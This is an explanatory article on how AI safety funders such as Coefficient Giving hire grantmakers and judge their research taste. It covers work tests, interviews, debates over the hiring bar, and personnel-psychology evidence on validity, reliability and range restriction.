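# Assessing research taste when hiring AI safety grantmakers

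## What an AI safety grantmaker does and what research taste means in the job

AI safety is a field that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes work on law and policy as well as technical work such as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Philanthropy funds much of the field. A grantmaker investigates possible grants and recommends which ones a funder should make; some funders call them programme officers or programme managers. A senior colleague or donor usually gives final approval, but has far less time to examine each grant and relies mostly on the grantmaker's written case.

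A funder hiring a grantmaker for technical research wants to know whether the candidate can tell promising research from unpromising research, an ability researchers call research taste. Most researchers believe they can recognise it in a colleague, but it is harder to measure in a stranger during a hiring round of a few weeks.

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (the field's largest funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025), estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles.

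Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Its technical team had only three grantmakers in late 2025 and expected to make more than $130 million of grants that year, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. That is over $40 million per grantmaker. Coefficient's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) gives a lower average, above $10 million a year per grantmaker, across all its teams for global catastrophic risks. More money may follow. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the charitable pledge of Anthropic's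 seven co-founders at $112 billion, though nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

### Passive and active grantmaking

In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker evaluates proposals that applicants send in. Coefficient Giving describes each investigation as "a focused, practical research project" on whether to fund the proposal and at what level.

Sophie Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, splits the investigation into the value of the project and the fit of the applicant. The grantmaker asks whether the project matters, what would most likely make it fail, and in what circumstances it would do harm. The grantmaker also asks whether the applicant is competent and what former colleagues think of them. Expertise in a subject helps a great deal in judging the project but, as 80,000 Hours points out, rather less in judging the people. Research taste also helps mainly with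 judging the project, so a candidate for the job could have plenty of it and still fund teams that fall apart.

80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They make rough cost-effectiveness estimates for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. This makes hiring harder, because gut feeling leaves far fewer assumptions for a second person to check than a spreadsheet does.

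The grantmaker can also do more than approve or reject a proposal as written. They can ask for a budget that puts more money into one strand of the work and less into another, change the grant's length, or hold back the second half of the money until the team reaches certain milestones. They can suggest a hire the applicant hadn't considered, or fund the same team for a different project.

Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient, says the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing for one experiment. Mendel talked to him several times and encouraged him to plan something bigger. He eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something ambitious in formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The two later founded a company, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely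 to aim so high without the grant. A hiring test in which candidates only approve or reject the $10,000 request would not show whether they would have encouraged the larger project.

In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what research should exist and finds or persuades people to do it. They might write a request for proposals (a public call describing the work a funder wants to support), design a new funding programme, or draft a plan for an organisation and then look for a founder. This can take more of their time than reviewing applications. Mendel writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals into the pipeline.

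Hazell's own work supplies a modest example. He noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, could run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea. His advice and a grant from Coefficient tipped the decision, by the account in 80,000 Hours. Behind a suggestion like this lies a lot of reading and talking. The tasks that MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page sets out for trainees in technical grantmaking include written assessments of a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, interviews with outside experts, and literature reviews for future calls. (MATS is a research training programme.)

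Active work takes more staff time per dollar, and it can fail in its own ways. Kim describes a grantmaker who pitches a project to someone, lets them put effort into an application, and then has to reject them after finding during the evaluation that they are the wrong person. She thinks the trouble comes from asking one person to diagnose what a field needs, design a project to meet that need, and match the project to a person. In her view, these are separate skills, and funders should split them up. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, already does some of this by paying $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the proposer wants to run the project.

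Most funders haven't split the jobs, so a new hire has to do all of them. An assessment built on incoming proposals shows how the candidate reacts to other people's ideas, but much less about whether the candidate would notice that a needed project is missing.

### What research taste consists of

Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson wrote a short wiki entry, *Research Taste*, for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. It defines research taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, gave a broader account in 2025 that covers every open-ended decision in a project. Choosing the problem is the most visible of these decisions. Later ones include choosing which odd result to pursue and judging whether a planned experiment will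 settle the question.

Nanda breaks taste down into four ingredients:

- **Intuition** is the quick reaction that a direction feels promising, or that an explanation is too simple. It develops slowly, through repeated exposure and correction.
- **A conceptual framework** is explicit knowledge of how the subject works. In interpretability, it includes the mechanics of the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a sense of what each standard technique can establish. With it, a researcher can explain why an idea should work, and sometimes overrule a gut feeling.
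- **The strategic picture** is an understanding of what the field has tried, what remains open, and which advances would matter. Nanda works on interpretability partly to make advanced AI safe, so for him it includes asking which work leads to better outcomes.
- **Conviction** is enough belief in a direction to carry on through setbacks.

Interviewers should be wary of conviction. Nanda observes that people generally acquire it long before they acquire correct intuitions, so a candidate's confidence in a research agenda is very little evidence that the agenda is good. The conceptual framework is the easiest ingredient of research taste to examine, because a candidate can write it down and an expert can check it for mistakes. Intuition shows only in a candidate's choices, which can't be used as evidence until someone learns how they turned out.

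A small edge in taste can matter a lot, because research involves many choices in a row. If a proof needs four correct steps, a mathematician who picks the right step 80% of the time completes it on a given attempt with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. One who picks the right step 60% of the time completes it with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%, which is less than a third as often.

Nanda compares developing research taste to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves as it sees examples. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed. It can take months to find out whether the underlying idea was good, and years to find out whether a problem or strategic direction was the right choice. People therefore tend to become good at designing experiments well before they become good at choosing what to work on. A mentor can speed up the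 process by judging ideas immediately, but the apprentice then learns the mentor's opinion, which may be wrong.

### How a grantmaker's taste differs from a researcher's

A grantmaker relies most on the part of research taste that is slowest to learn, choosing problems and directions, and gets little practice at the parts that are faster to learn. A researcher who picks a bad experiment usually finds out soon, because they have to run it. A grantmaker reads a plan, recommends a grant, then hears from the team at check-ins, which may be every other week or once a year.

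Grantmakers also have to judge research across many subjects. One request for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours, and few people have done research in all the areas those projects cover. Nanda warns that taste often transfers poorly between fields, so an excellent researcher in one area of alignment may not judge other areas well. Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed in research, but he reports that strong researchers sometimes turn out to have qualities that disqualify them as grantmakers.

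Choosing between research areas may matter more than choosing between projects within an area. The essay *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* estimates that the next project in a great area is worth far more than ten times as much as the next project in a mediocre one. This is one donor's estimate of something nobody has measured. If it is even roughly right, a candidate could rank ten interpretability proposals perfectly and still lack the most important judgment, which is whether interpretability deserves the money.

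In *More on Deferral* (2026), Alex Lawsen draws on his own work as a senior programme officer at Coefficient. He thinks that if grantmakers become world class at anything, it is at "holding a detailed, opinionated map of a field". Researchers know their own areas better than the grantmaker ever will, but it isn't their job to track every neighbouring effort, compare five proposals that address similar problems, or notice that a gap has stayed open for years. Lawsen adds that a grantmaker without enough technical depth risks following only the "legible social surface" of the field, which presumably means things like who is well known and who works with whom. An interviewer can easily mistake ease in discussing these things for taste, because both produce confident opinions about which groups do good work.

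Such a map helps a grantmaker form inside views, which are judgments reached by reasoning about the research itself. Coefficient Giving told applicants for its technical team that it expects to rely significantly on grantmakers' inside views about individual grants, and often about whole research agendas. Nobody can form inside views on everything, so a grantmaker also has to defer to other people's judgment.

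Lawsen argues that deferring well to experts takes a good deal of independent thought, even though deferral sounds like the opposite of taste. His best evidence is what happens when experts disagree. On questions with tens of millions of dollars at stake, he has asked two of the world's top five or so experts in the relevant domain and received contradictory answers. On his account, the grantmaker then has to listen to each expert's reasons for thinking that one thing will cause another, check whether those reasons hold up, push back where they don't, and judge the replies. By that stage the grantmaker is forming an inside view, using the experts as very well-informed sources. It also helps to work out how much the decision depends on the dispute, because if the project deserves funding whichever expert is right, the grantmaker doesn't need to resolve it.

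Even when experts agree, they may be answering a different question from the one the grantmaker needs answered. For example, an expert who is asked whether a technique for monitoring AI systems works may say yes, meaning that it works on today's models. If the grant would pay for a tool that comes into use in three years, the grantmaker needs to know whether the technique will work on the models of that time. A grantmaker who knows too little about the subject won't notice that the expert answered a different question.

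Lawsen wrote this to recruit people with technical backgrounds and drew on his own experience, so it doesn't prove that grantmakers who defer this way choose better grants. Still, it gives an assessor something concrete to look for. A candidate who can say what they would ask an expert, and what answer would change their mind, has shown more than one who only names the right expert.

### Criterion, validity and reliability

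Personnel psychologists, who study how employers select staff, have three terms for discussing whether a hiring method works.

The criterion is the later performance that a hiring method should predict. If a bus company gives applicants a driving test because it wants to avoid crashes, the criterion is the number of crashes each driver has in the first year, and the test score is only a way of predicting that number.

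Validity is how strongly scores on the method correlate with the criterion, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If drivers with high and low test scores crash equally often, the test has a validity of 0. If the validity is 0.3, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. When scores and performance both follow a bell curve, these applicants score higher than about 84% of the others, but their average performance is better than that of only about 62%. Such a test is useful to a company that hires many drivers, but it will still give the wrong impression of many individuals.

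Reliability is how much repeated or independent gradings of the same thing agree. If two examiners watch the same bus driving test and their marks agree no more than they would by chance, the score depends on which examiner gave it.

Low reliability also limits the validity that anyone can observe. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}} \times R_{\text{criterion}}}$$

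where $R$ stands for the reliability of each measure. Say that graders of a test agree with a reliability of 0.6, and that later ratings of job performance reach 0.5. Even if the ability behind the test determined job performance completely, the observed correlation would be only $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. Both numbers matter when the test is a judgment about research and the criterion is another judgment about research.

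### Why nobody can simply check the results

A funder would like to know how much each grantmaker's recommendations reduced the danger from AI, compared with what another grantmaker would have recommended, but it has no way to measure this.

Part of the problem is that a grant's results can take years to appear. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The programme's first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant looks excellent today, but a manager reviewing it a year after the award would have had little evidence to judge it by. Even now, the evidence covers alumni's careers but doesn't show whether they have made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will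 know with much confidence which grants helped to prevent it.

Coefficient aims for a social return of at least 2,000 times its spending, but 80,000 Hours explains in a note that this target applies only to global health and wellbeing, not to AI safety.

Failed grants are also hard to interpret. Many funders practise hits-based giving, which accepts frequent failures in return for a few very large successes, so a failed project may have been a sensible bet. Some grantmakers do regret particular grants, and those who spoke to 80,000 Hours mentioned advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. To tell bad luck from bad judgment, a manager would need to see many grants by the same person and know something about what happened to the proposals that person turned down, though rejected projects that never start leave no results to examine.

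The workforce is also so small that a study of everyone in it could barely distinguish a good hiring method from a useless one. Suppose that all 60 people at the top of Hazell's estimate took the same test, that someone could score their real performance years later, and that the two scores correlated at 0.3. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.51. With 30 people, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the study couldn't rule out that the test is worthless.

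So anyone who wants to check a hiring method has to use a substitute criterion. Colleagues' opinions are quick to collect, but colleagues may favour a person who shares their views, and alignment researchers disagree about which work is promising. Published papers are easy to count, but this favours research that journals and conferences like, whether or not it reduces risk. Later funding can show that someone else thought a project worth supporting, but in AI safety it often comes from the same funder as the first grant. Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, by an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites.

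## What funders disclose about how they hire

A funder that can't measure its grantmakers' results still has to tell applicants what it wants. Coefficient Giving described what it wanted in detail for two hiring rounds, one for technical AI safety in late 2025 and one for its other catastrophic-risk teams in spring 2026. Its staff have also argued publicly with people who think it turns away too many candidates.

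### The technical round of late 2025

Coefficient Giving advertised technical jobs at three levels of seniority, with a single application and a deadline of 24 November. Applicants answered questions on a form and uploaded a CV. Coefficient planned to invite the stronger ones to a paid work test, a graded task resembling the job, and to tell them in the invitation which level they were being considered for. It expected the test to take six to eight hours and gave candidates from about mid-December until early or mid-January to complete it. Coefficient scheduled interviews for late January and early February and hoped to make offers in February.

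It told applicants that it might use AI to help with the initial screening, but that they could opt out and a person would carefully review every application before any decision. It gave no feedback in the early stages, even on the work test, so a candidate who failed the test wouldn't learn whether the graders disagreed with their view of the research or found their writing unclear.

The advertisement doesn't include the application questions, but it lists seven qualities of a good candidate, three of which are proxies for research taste. Coefficient asks for familiarity with AI safety, including well-thought-out views on the sources of catastrophic risk and on the cases for and against various research directions. This is close to what Nanda calls the strategic picture. Technical literacy means being comfortable judging a proposal's feasibility, novelty and potential contribution to its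 research area, which draws on what he calls the conceptual framework. Good judgment is broader and includes identifying the most important considerations, knowing when to investigate further and when to move on, and forming reasonable views of people and organisations.

The other four are productivity, clear communication, willingness to push large and vague projects forward, and published research in technical AI safety. Publications are useful, especially for the senior jobs, but Coefficient doesn't require them.

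Almost all of these qualities concern how a candidate thinks and works, and none concerns whether the candidate's past opinions about research turned out to be right. Someone could explain the arguments for and against interpretability very well and still reach the wrong conclusion about it. Publications are the closest thing on the list to a track record, but they show that a person can do research, which is a different skill from choosing among other people's projects.

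Candidates can also learn what the employer thinks. The 80,000 Hours career guide, written by someone who used to write for Coefficient, says that reading Coefficient's blog will make someone a stronger candidate. This is sensible advice for applicants, but it makes taste harder to assess, because a candidate who has absorbed the funder's priorities will sound as if they have good taste to a grader who shares them.

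### The 2026 round for other teams

The second round covered AI governance and policy, biosecurity, building up the field's workforce, special projects in case transformative AI arrives soon, and the executive team. Coefficient Giving planned to hire more than ten people and said the skills for these jobs are hard to predict from CVs alone.

Most of the jobs didn't require technical expertise. Coefficient Giving told applicants, for example, that they didn't need to be able to replicate a technical paper. Exceptions included a specialist role in AI information security. The governance team was particularly interested in people with a technical background, policy experience or time at a leading AI company. The biosecurity team reported that many of its most effective grantmakers had come from outside biology.

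Coefficient described good judgment in almost the same way as in the technical round, but it asked for critical thinking instead of technical literacy. It described critical thinking as grasping complex issues quickly, finding the best arguments on both sides and evaluating claims sceptically. It also asked for ambition, speed and social awareness. Coefficient seems to treat judgment as a general ability that a technical grantmaker combines with knowledge of the subject. That may be reasonable for jobs that mostly involve judging policies and organisations, but it wouldn't justify moving a good policy grantmaker straight into technical work, given Nanda's warning that research taste often transfers poorly between fields.

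All the teams shared one selection process, and Coefficient didn't decide which team a candidate would join until the final stages. The advertisement doesn't describe the stages. Coefficient does say there that it uses AI screening, this time also to detect whether candidates used AI to draft their applications, and it promises that a person makes every decision.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, promoted the round in a forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), where he wrote that Coefficient had extended the deadline by a week, to 24 May, because it had received too few applications. In June a pseudonymous commenter posted what they said was the rejection email. If it is genuine, over 1,500 people applied, and the selection process included project proposals and a brief assignment. According to the email, the strongest proposals identified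 opportunities that were plausibly important, neglected and tractable. On the assignment, Coefficient looked for calibrated reasoning under uncertainty, comfort with expected value, and clear writing.

Asking candidates to propose projects is a good idea because it tests whether they can notice that something is missing. But graders must still decide which ideas are promising, and they will rarely find out what would have happened to the ones they marked down.

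### Open competition and private recruiting

In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, a staff member said that only a minority of hires came through referrals or active networking, though they had no exact figures. They said the organisation puts a lot of weight on anonymised work tests to avoid favouring people with connections.

Coefficient has also recruited privately. In the same session, Muehlhauser said that he had hired Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell through a couple of non-public rounds. Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical team at the time, had hired Max Nadeau through private recruiting. A private round can use the same tests as a public one, but only people who hear about it can take them. Reputation and contacts therefore matter more at the start, even if the final choice depends on the tests.

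The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety, appoints temporary recommenders. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has been one of them, said in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that the others were people who had been in the community for a while.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) suggests that would-be grantmakers keep an eye on several other funders and perhaps contact them directly, including Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Astralis Foundation (where he was about to start work) and the Long-Term Future Fund. He doesn't describe how these funders choose people. In his view, a good grantmaker can spot important things that nobody is working on, prefers breadth to depth, judges people well, has entrepreneurial drive and communicates well.

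A short list published outside Coefficient gives reasons why someone might be a poor fit for a similar job, chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. Linch, a participant in the 2023 session, had written it. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff largely agreed with the list and added another reason: being too attached to perfection and to decisions with a clean, beautiful justification. Hiring could easily miss this trait, because a long written test rewards people who justify their decisions well.

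### A thin pool of candidates

When Coefficient offered Jake Mendel his job on the technical team, it told him that he was the only candidate left. A year later the team hoped to hire three or four more people, and Mendel doubted that it would find enough.

This problem goes back to at least 2023, when Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy said that in hiring rounds he had helped run, his team would often have hired nobody if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable. He had also seen rounds end without a hire, and a colleague who had run about four rounds reported similar results. When Rose commented, a couple of weeks or so before the application deadline, the technical team had 53 applicants for all its openings, including one for an executive assistant. The governance team had about twice as many. Rose expected similar safety jobs at AI companies to attract far more applicants, partly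 because the companies paid more.

Mendel says the shortage exists mainly because most people who could succeed in research would rather do research. People who know the field well tend to be settled in other jobs. He doesn't say what disqualifies some of the strong researchers who do apply, but he mentions them while explaining that grantmaking calls for skills that matter less in research. They may therefore fall short in something like communication or judgment of people, in which case a test of research taste alone would have passed them.

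In the 2026 round, by contrast, if 1,500 people applied for ten jobs, the selection ratio (the share of candidates an employer hires) was at most about 1 in 150. Yet Muehlhauser wrote during that round that Coefficient routinely closes rounds with fewer hires than it had planned. This could happen if most applicants fall well short of what Coefficient wants, or if its tests miss many of the good ones. We can't tell which from the numbers alone.

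Some critics doubt that there is a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, estimated that around 1,400 people work full time on AI safety and around 50 are grantmakers. He thought a grantmaker should easily be able to handle the resulting 28 workers each. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was more useful to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Many of those people don't have a proposal yet, and finding them takes time.

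### How senior a candidate must be

Alexander had once asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire the many bright young people who want this kind of work. He quoted Hazell's answer as "Relatively senior (6+ years of work experience?) AI-safety-focused people." Alexander argued that if this was the real requirement, Coefficient should state it in its advertisements, because otherwise thousands of people would put effort into applications that had no chance.

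Muehlhauser replied that he didn't fully agree with Hazell. He said that specialist and senior jobs tend to need several years of experience, but that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four people his team had hired at that stage, including Levin and Hazell. Hazell then said that Alexander had misread him, and that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior. He thought that senior people were harder to find, partly because junior staff need managers, and that being bright was not enough.

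The advertisement for the technical round supports Muehlhauser's account. Coefficient Giving gave these typical backgrounds:

| Level | Experience in technical AI safety | Alternative route | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | 0.5–2 years | None listed | $126,000–171,000 |
| Associate Program Officer | 2–4 years | 0.5–2 years, plus 3 or more in other professional work | $172,000–234,000 |
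| Senior Program Officer | 5 or more years | 2 or more years, plus 6 or more in other professional work | $212,000–287,000 |

Coefficient Giving counts as experience any period in which a person spent much of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, so six months on a mentorship programme could be enough for the most junior level. In a parallel hiring round for other AI teams that November, it also said that one governance job was open to people earlier in their careers than the rest.

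A funder that hires someone with six months of experience has to judge the candidate's reasoning, because the candidate has almost no track record of choosing research directions.

Muehlhauser's four examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. He wrote that all four people moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within their first 18 months, which shows they were productive but not that they chose good grants. Levin and Hazell were hired through non-public rounds, so their success is little evidence that an open competition can identify talented beginners. Another commenter, Jenna Parr, pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford, and thought other new graduates should know this before judging their own chances.

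### Whether to lower the bar

Robi Rahman asked under Muehlhauser's post why Coefficient doesn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice says no. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire anyone below a high bar for overall fit. He said too few applicants seem to clear that bar, as far as Coefficient can tell in the limited time it and the candidates spend. He keeps the bar high partly because managers' time is scarce. Rahman replied that Coefficient should then hire more managers. An anonymous commenter suspected vanity about working at a "talent-dense" organisation.

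Some staff have doubts too. In 2023, Rose guessed, without much confidence, that the bar had been somewhat too high. Mendel expected his team to lower its bar slightly in the 2025 round. He thought that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm, but acknowledged that Coefficient might be making the wrong trade-off.

How much a funder loses by hiring runners-up depends on how well its selection process predicts performance. Suppose 1,500 people apply, their scores follow a bell curve, and those scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance. On average, the ten highest scorers will perform about 0.84 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and the next ten about 0.70 standard deviations better. The difference is small, and many people in the second group would outperform people in the first. If Coefficient would happily hire the first ten, it has little reason to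 refuse the next ten.

This calculation only compares applicants with each other. If neither group is likely to meet the job's requirements, it makes sense to hire from neither. A bad hire can also do more harm than leaving the position unfilled, for example by funding research that discredits a promising approach.

Alexander also objected to the bar by pointing to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. If this works, he argued, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, those recommenders almost always respond to applications, while most of the staff time his team expected to gain from the round would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more time and context. He also knew things about some of the fund's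 grantees that made him less optimistic about them, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have made the same choices.

His answer justifies a high hiring bar better for active grantmaking than for passive grantmaking. A funder could hire more people to review incoming proposals and reserve the hardest tests for those who will create new projects. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted much more evidence of how well active grantmaking works before accepting that funders need more people to do it.

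Funders could also keep their hiring bar and investigate each grant less thoroughly, as a commenter called Buhl suggested. Hazell replied in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

### What came of the rounds

Coefficient Giving was still short of staff after both rounds, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The post doesn't state how many people Coefficient hired in either round. Coefficient most wants experienced people who can set strategy and build new programmes, and it invites them to submit an expression of interest even when no job is open. In a later round, advertised as *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, it sought the founding members of a new policy team under Caleb Watney, a recent hire.

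At least three people joined the technical team in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Matt MacDermott* describes a former research scientist with a doctorate in computer science, and its profile *Aidan Ewart* describes a former undergraduate who had held a research fellowship at Anthropic. Both joined in January, before the technical round was due to produce offers, so they may have been hired another way. A third profile, *Erin Robertson*, describes a recruit who started in May and had founded and co-directed an AI safety charity, overseeing its growth from two employees to more than 20. The three had quite different grounds for claiming good judgment, and the profiles don't explain what persuaded Coefficient to hire each of them.

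New recruits soon handle large sums. MacDermott had been in the job for less than a year when he and Mendel, who had joined well before him, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker leading the investigation. With fewer colleagues checking each decision, misjudging a candidate's research taste is more likely to lead to a bad grant.

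## Work tests and interviews

Candidates at Coefficient Giving usually take a work test before anyone interviews them, so those who do poorly on it usually don't get to explain their views in person. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, the organisation described how it builds and grades these tests. Muehlhauser published a frank account of how well they worked in one hiring round.

### How Open Philanthropy builds and grades a test

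In an interview that Open Philanthropy published, Anya Hunt, its recruiting manager at the time, explained that staff design a work test by starting from a small task they might give a new colleague. Its careers page gives the example of a research candidate who reads a set of materials and builds a cost-effectiveness model from them. Open Philanthropy's own staff write every test, and it pays candidates for their time, partly so that money doesn't stop anyone from applying.

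Most candidates who get far enough take two or three tests. The early ones check basic abilities such as clear writing. The later ones allow a wider range of answers and approaches, because Hunt wants to see creativity and judgment. For a grantmaker, an early test might be to summarise a technical paper, and a later one to decide which of its open questions deserves funding. Research taste shows mainly in open-ended tasks like the second, which are also the hardest to grade.

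Graders mark most of the tests without knowing who wrote them. Hunt stopped asking for cover letters because their formatting made it hard to hide the writer's identity, and candidates now type their answers into a form. At later stages, tests may be partly or wholly in person.

Candidates generally advance to the next round only if they meet a standard that staff set in advance. This stops graders from lowering the bar to fill a vacancy, but a weak group of applicants may produce no hires. It also requires staff to know beforehand what a good answer looks like, which is easy enough for a writing exercise but much harder for a question about which research direction is promising.

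Before using a test, Open Philanthropy pays people to try it out. Some tests went through several versions in a year before Hunt's team was satisfied, and Hunt admits that early versions caused some candidates unnecessary work or stress. A trial run can reveal confusing instructions or a question that everyone answers equally well, but not whether high scorers go on to make good grants.

Hunt also says that impressive résumés do "a surprisingly bad job" of predicting how people perform on the tests. This compares one predictor with another, and doesn't show which better predicts job performance. Suppose that résumés and tests each correlate at 0.3 with later performance, but not at all with each other. Résumés would then be no help in predicting test scores, yet an average of the two would correlate at about 0.42 with performance, which is better than either alone.

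### What the 2018 tests showed

*Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, March 2019) describes an Open Philanthropy hiring round in which candidates went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy adapted some of the tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years, and wrote a new one that simulated evaluating a possible grant.

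Muehlhauser's team thought GiveWell's tests were fairer and more reliably informative than the new test, because the graders had clear expectations of a good answer. The new test was closer to the job and "somewhat diagnostic", but it may have given too much credit to people who already knew particular ideas. The team had expected this problem but hadn't had time to develop a better test.

Psychologists had already raised a similar concern about work samples, their name for tests of this kind. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) discusses the possibility that these tests pick out people with more experience but no more aptitude. In AI safety, a candidate who has spent two years around alignment researchers has already heard the standard objections to most research agendas, while an equally able physicist has to think of them during the test.

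Blind grading can still favor candidates who think like the graders, because it hides a candidate's name but not their vocabulary or assumptions. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's 2018 tests, 90% had heard about the jobs through several sources in its existing networks. Those networks may contain the most suitable people, or the tests may have rewarded people for thinking like the graders. Muehlhauser doesn't say what share of all applicants came from the same networks, so the figure fits either explanation.

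The tests also left a lot of uncertainty about the people who passed them. Open Philanthropy invited the strongest candidates to a trial period, and usually didn't have a good idea of whether someone suited the job until about two months in, partly because it hadn't yet worked out what some of the research analysts would do. It hired four of the 12 trial participants, plus one candidate whose test results were so good that it hired them without a trial.

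Neither Hunt nor Muehlhauser gives figures on whether people with higher test scores performed better later. The best numbers come from other occupations.

### What research on hiring finds

Personnel psychologists have run hundreds of studies comparing scores on a hiring method with later ratings of job performance. For more than twenty years, employers relied on Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that most of the figures overstated how well hiring methods predict job performance.

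The table gives old and new estimates for six methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* how much validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the range that should contain the middle 80% of cases.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
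| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The top-ranked methods are all specific to the job, which supports Open Philanthropy's decision to build its own tests, although a validity of 0.33 leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. The studies cover ordinary jobs, in which a supervisor can usually see whether someone is doing well. Ratings of an AI safety grantmaker would depend much more on the rater's opinions about research.

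Job-knowledge tests predict performance better when the knowledge is specific to the job. Across 164 studies, the average correlation with job performance was 0.22 before any statistical correction. It was 0.31 in the 59 studies that used job-specific tests. Some of the other studies used less relevant tests, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. A funder that wants to use a job-knowledge test should therefore ask about the research areas the grantmaker will cover rather than machine learning in general. For example, it could ask what a standard interpretability technique can and can't establish.

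The figure for years of experience suggests that, among people who get hired, time worked is a weak guide to how good they are. Funders that advertise jobs by seniority therefore have reason to be cautious. The figure doesn't show that newcomers do as well as everyone else, because employers rarely hire people with no relevant background and the studies can't include people who were never hired.

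The estimated validity of general cognitive ability tests has fallen the most since 1998. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a corrected validity of 0.22.

### Range restriction

The main statistical reason for the revision is range restriction. A correlation looks weaker when everyone in the sample has similar scores. Suppose the bus company's driving test correlates at 0.3 with safe driving among all applicants, and the company hires the top-scoring half. When it later compares scores with crash records, it has data only on the people it hired. Their scores vary only about 60% as much as all applicants' scores, and the correlation among them is about 0.19.

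In general, if $u$ is the spread of scores among the people hired divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is

$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2(1-u^2)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among all applicants. A researcher who knows $u$ can run the formula backwards to recover $r$ from data on the people who were hired.

Earlier meta-analyses made this correction far too often. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already worked for the employer and had been hired another way, such as by interview. Hiring people another way barely narrows the spread of their test scores. Even if the interview and the test correlated at 0.5, about the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of method, hiring the top 30% on the interview would reduce the spread of test scores by only about 10%. Meta-analysts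 had taken a large correction from the minority of studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the studies.

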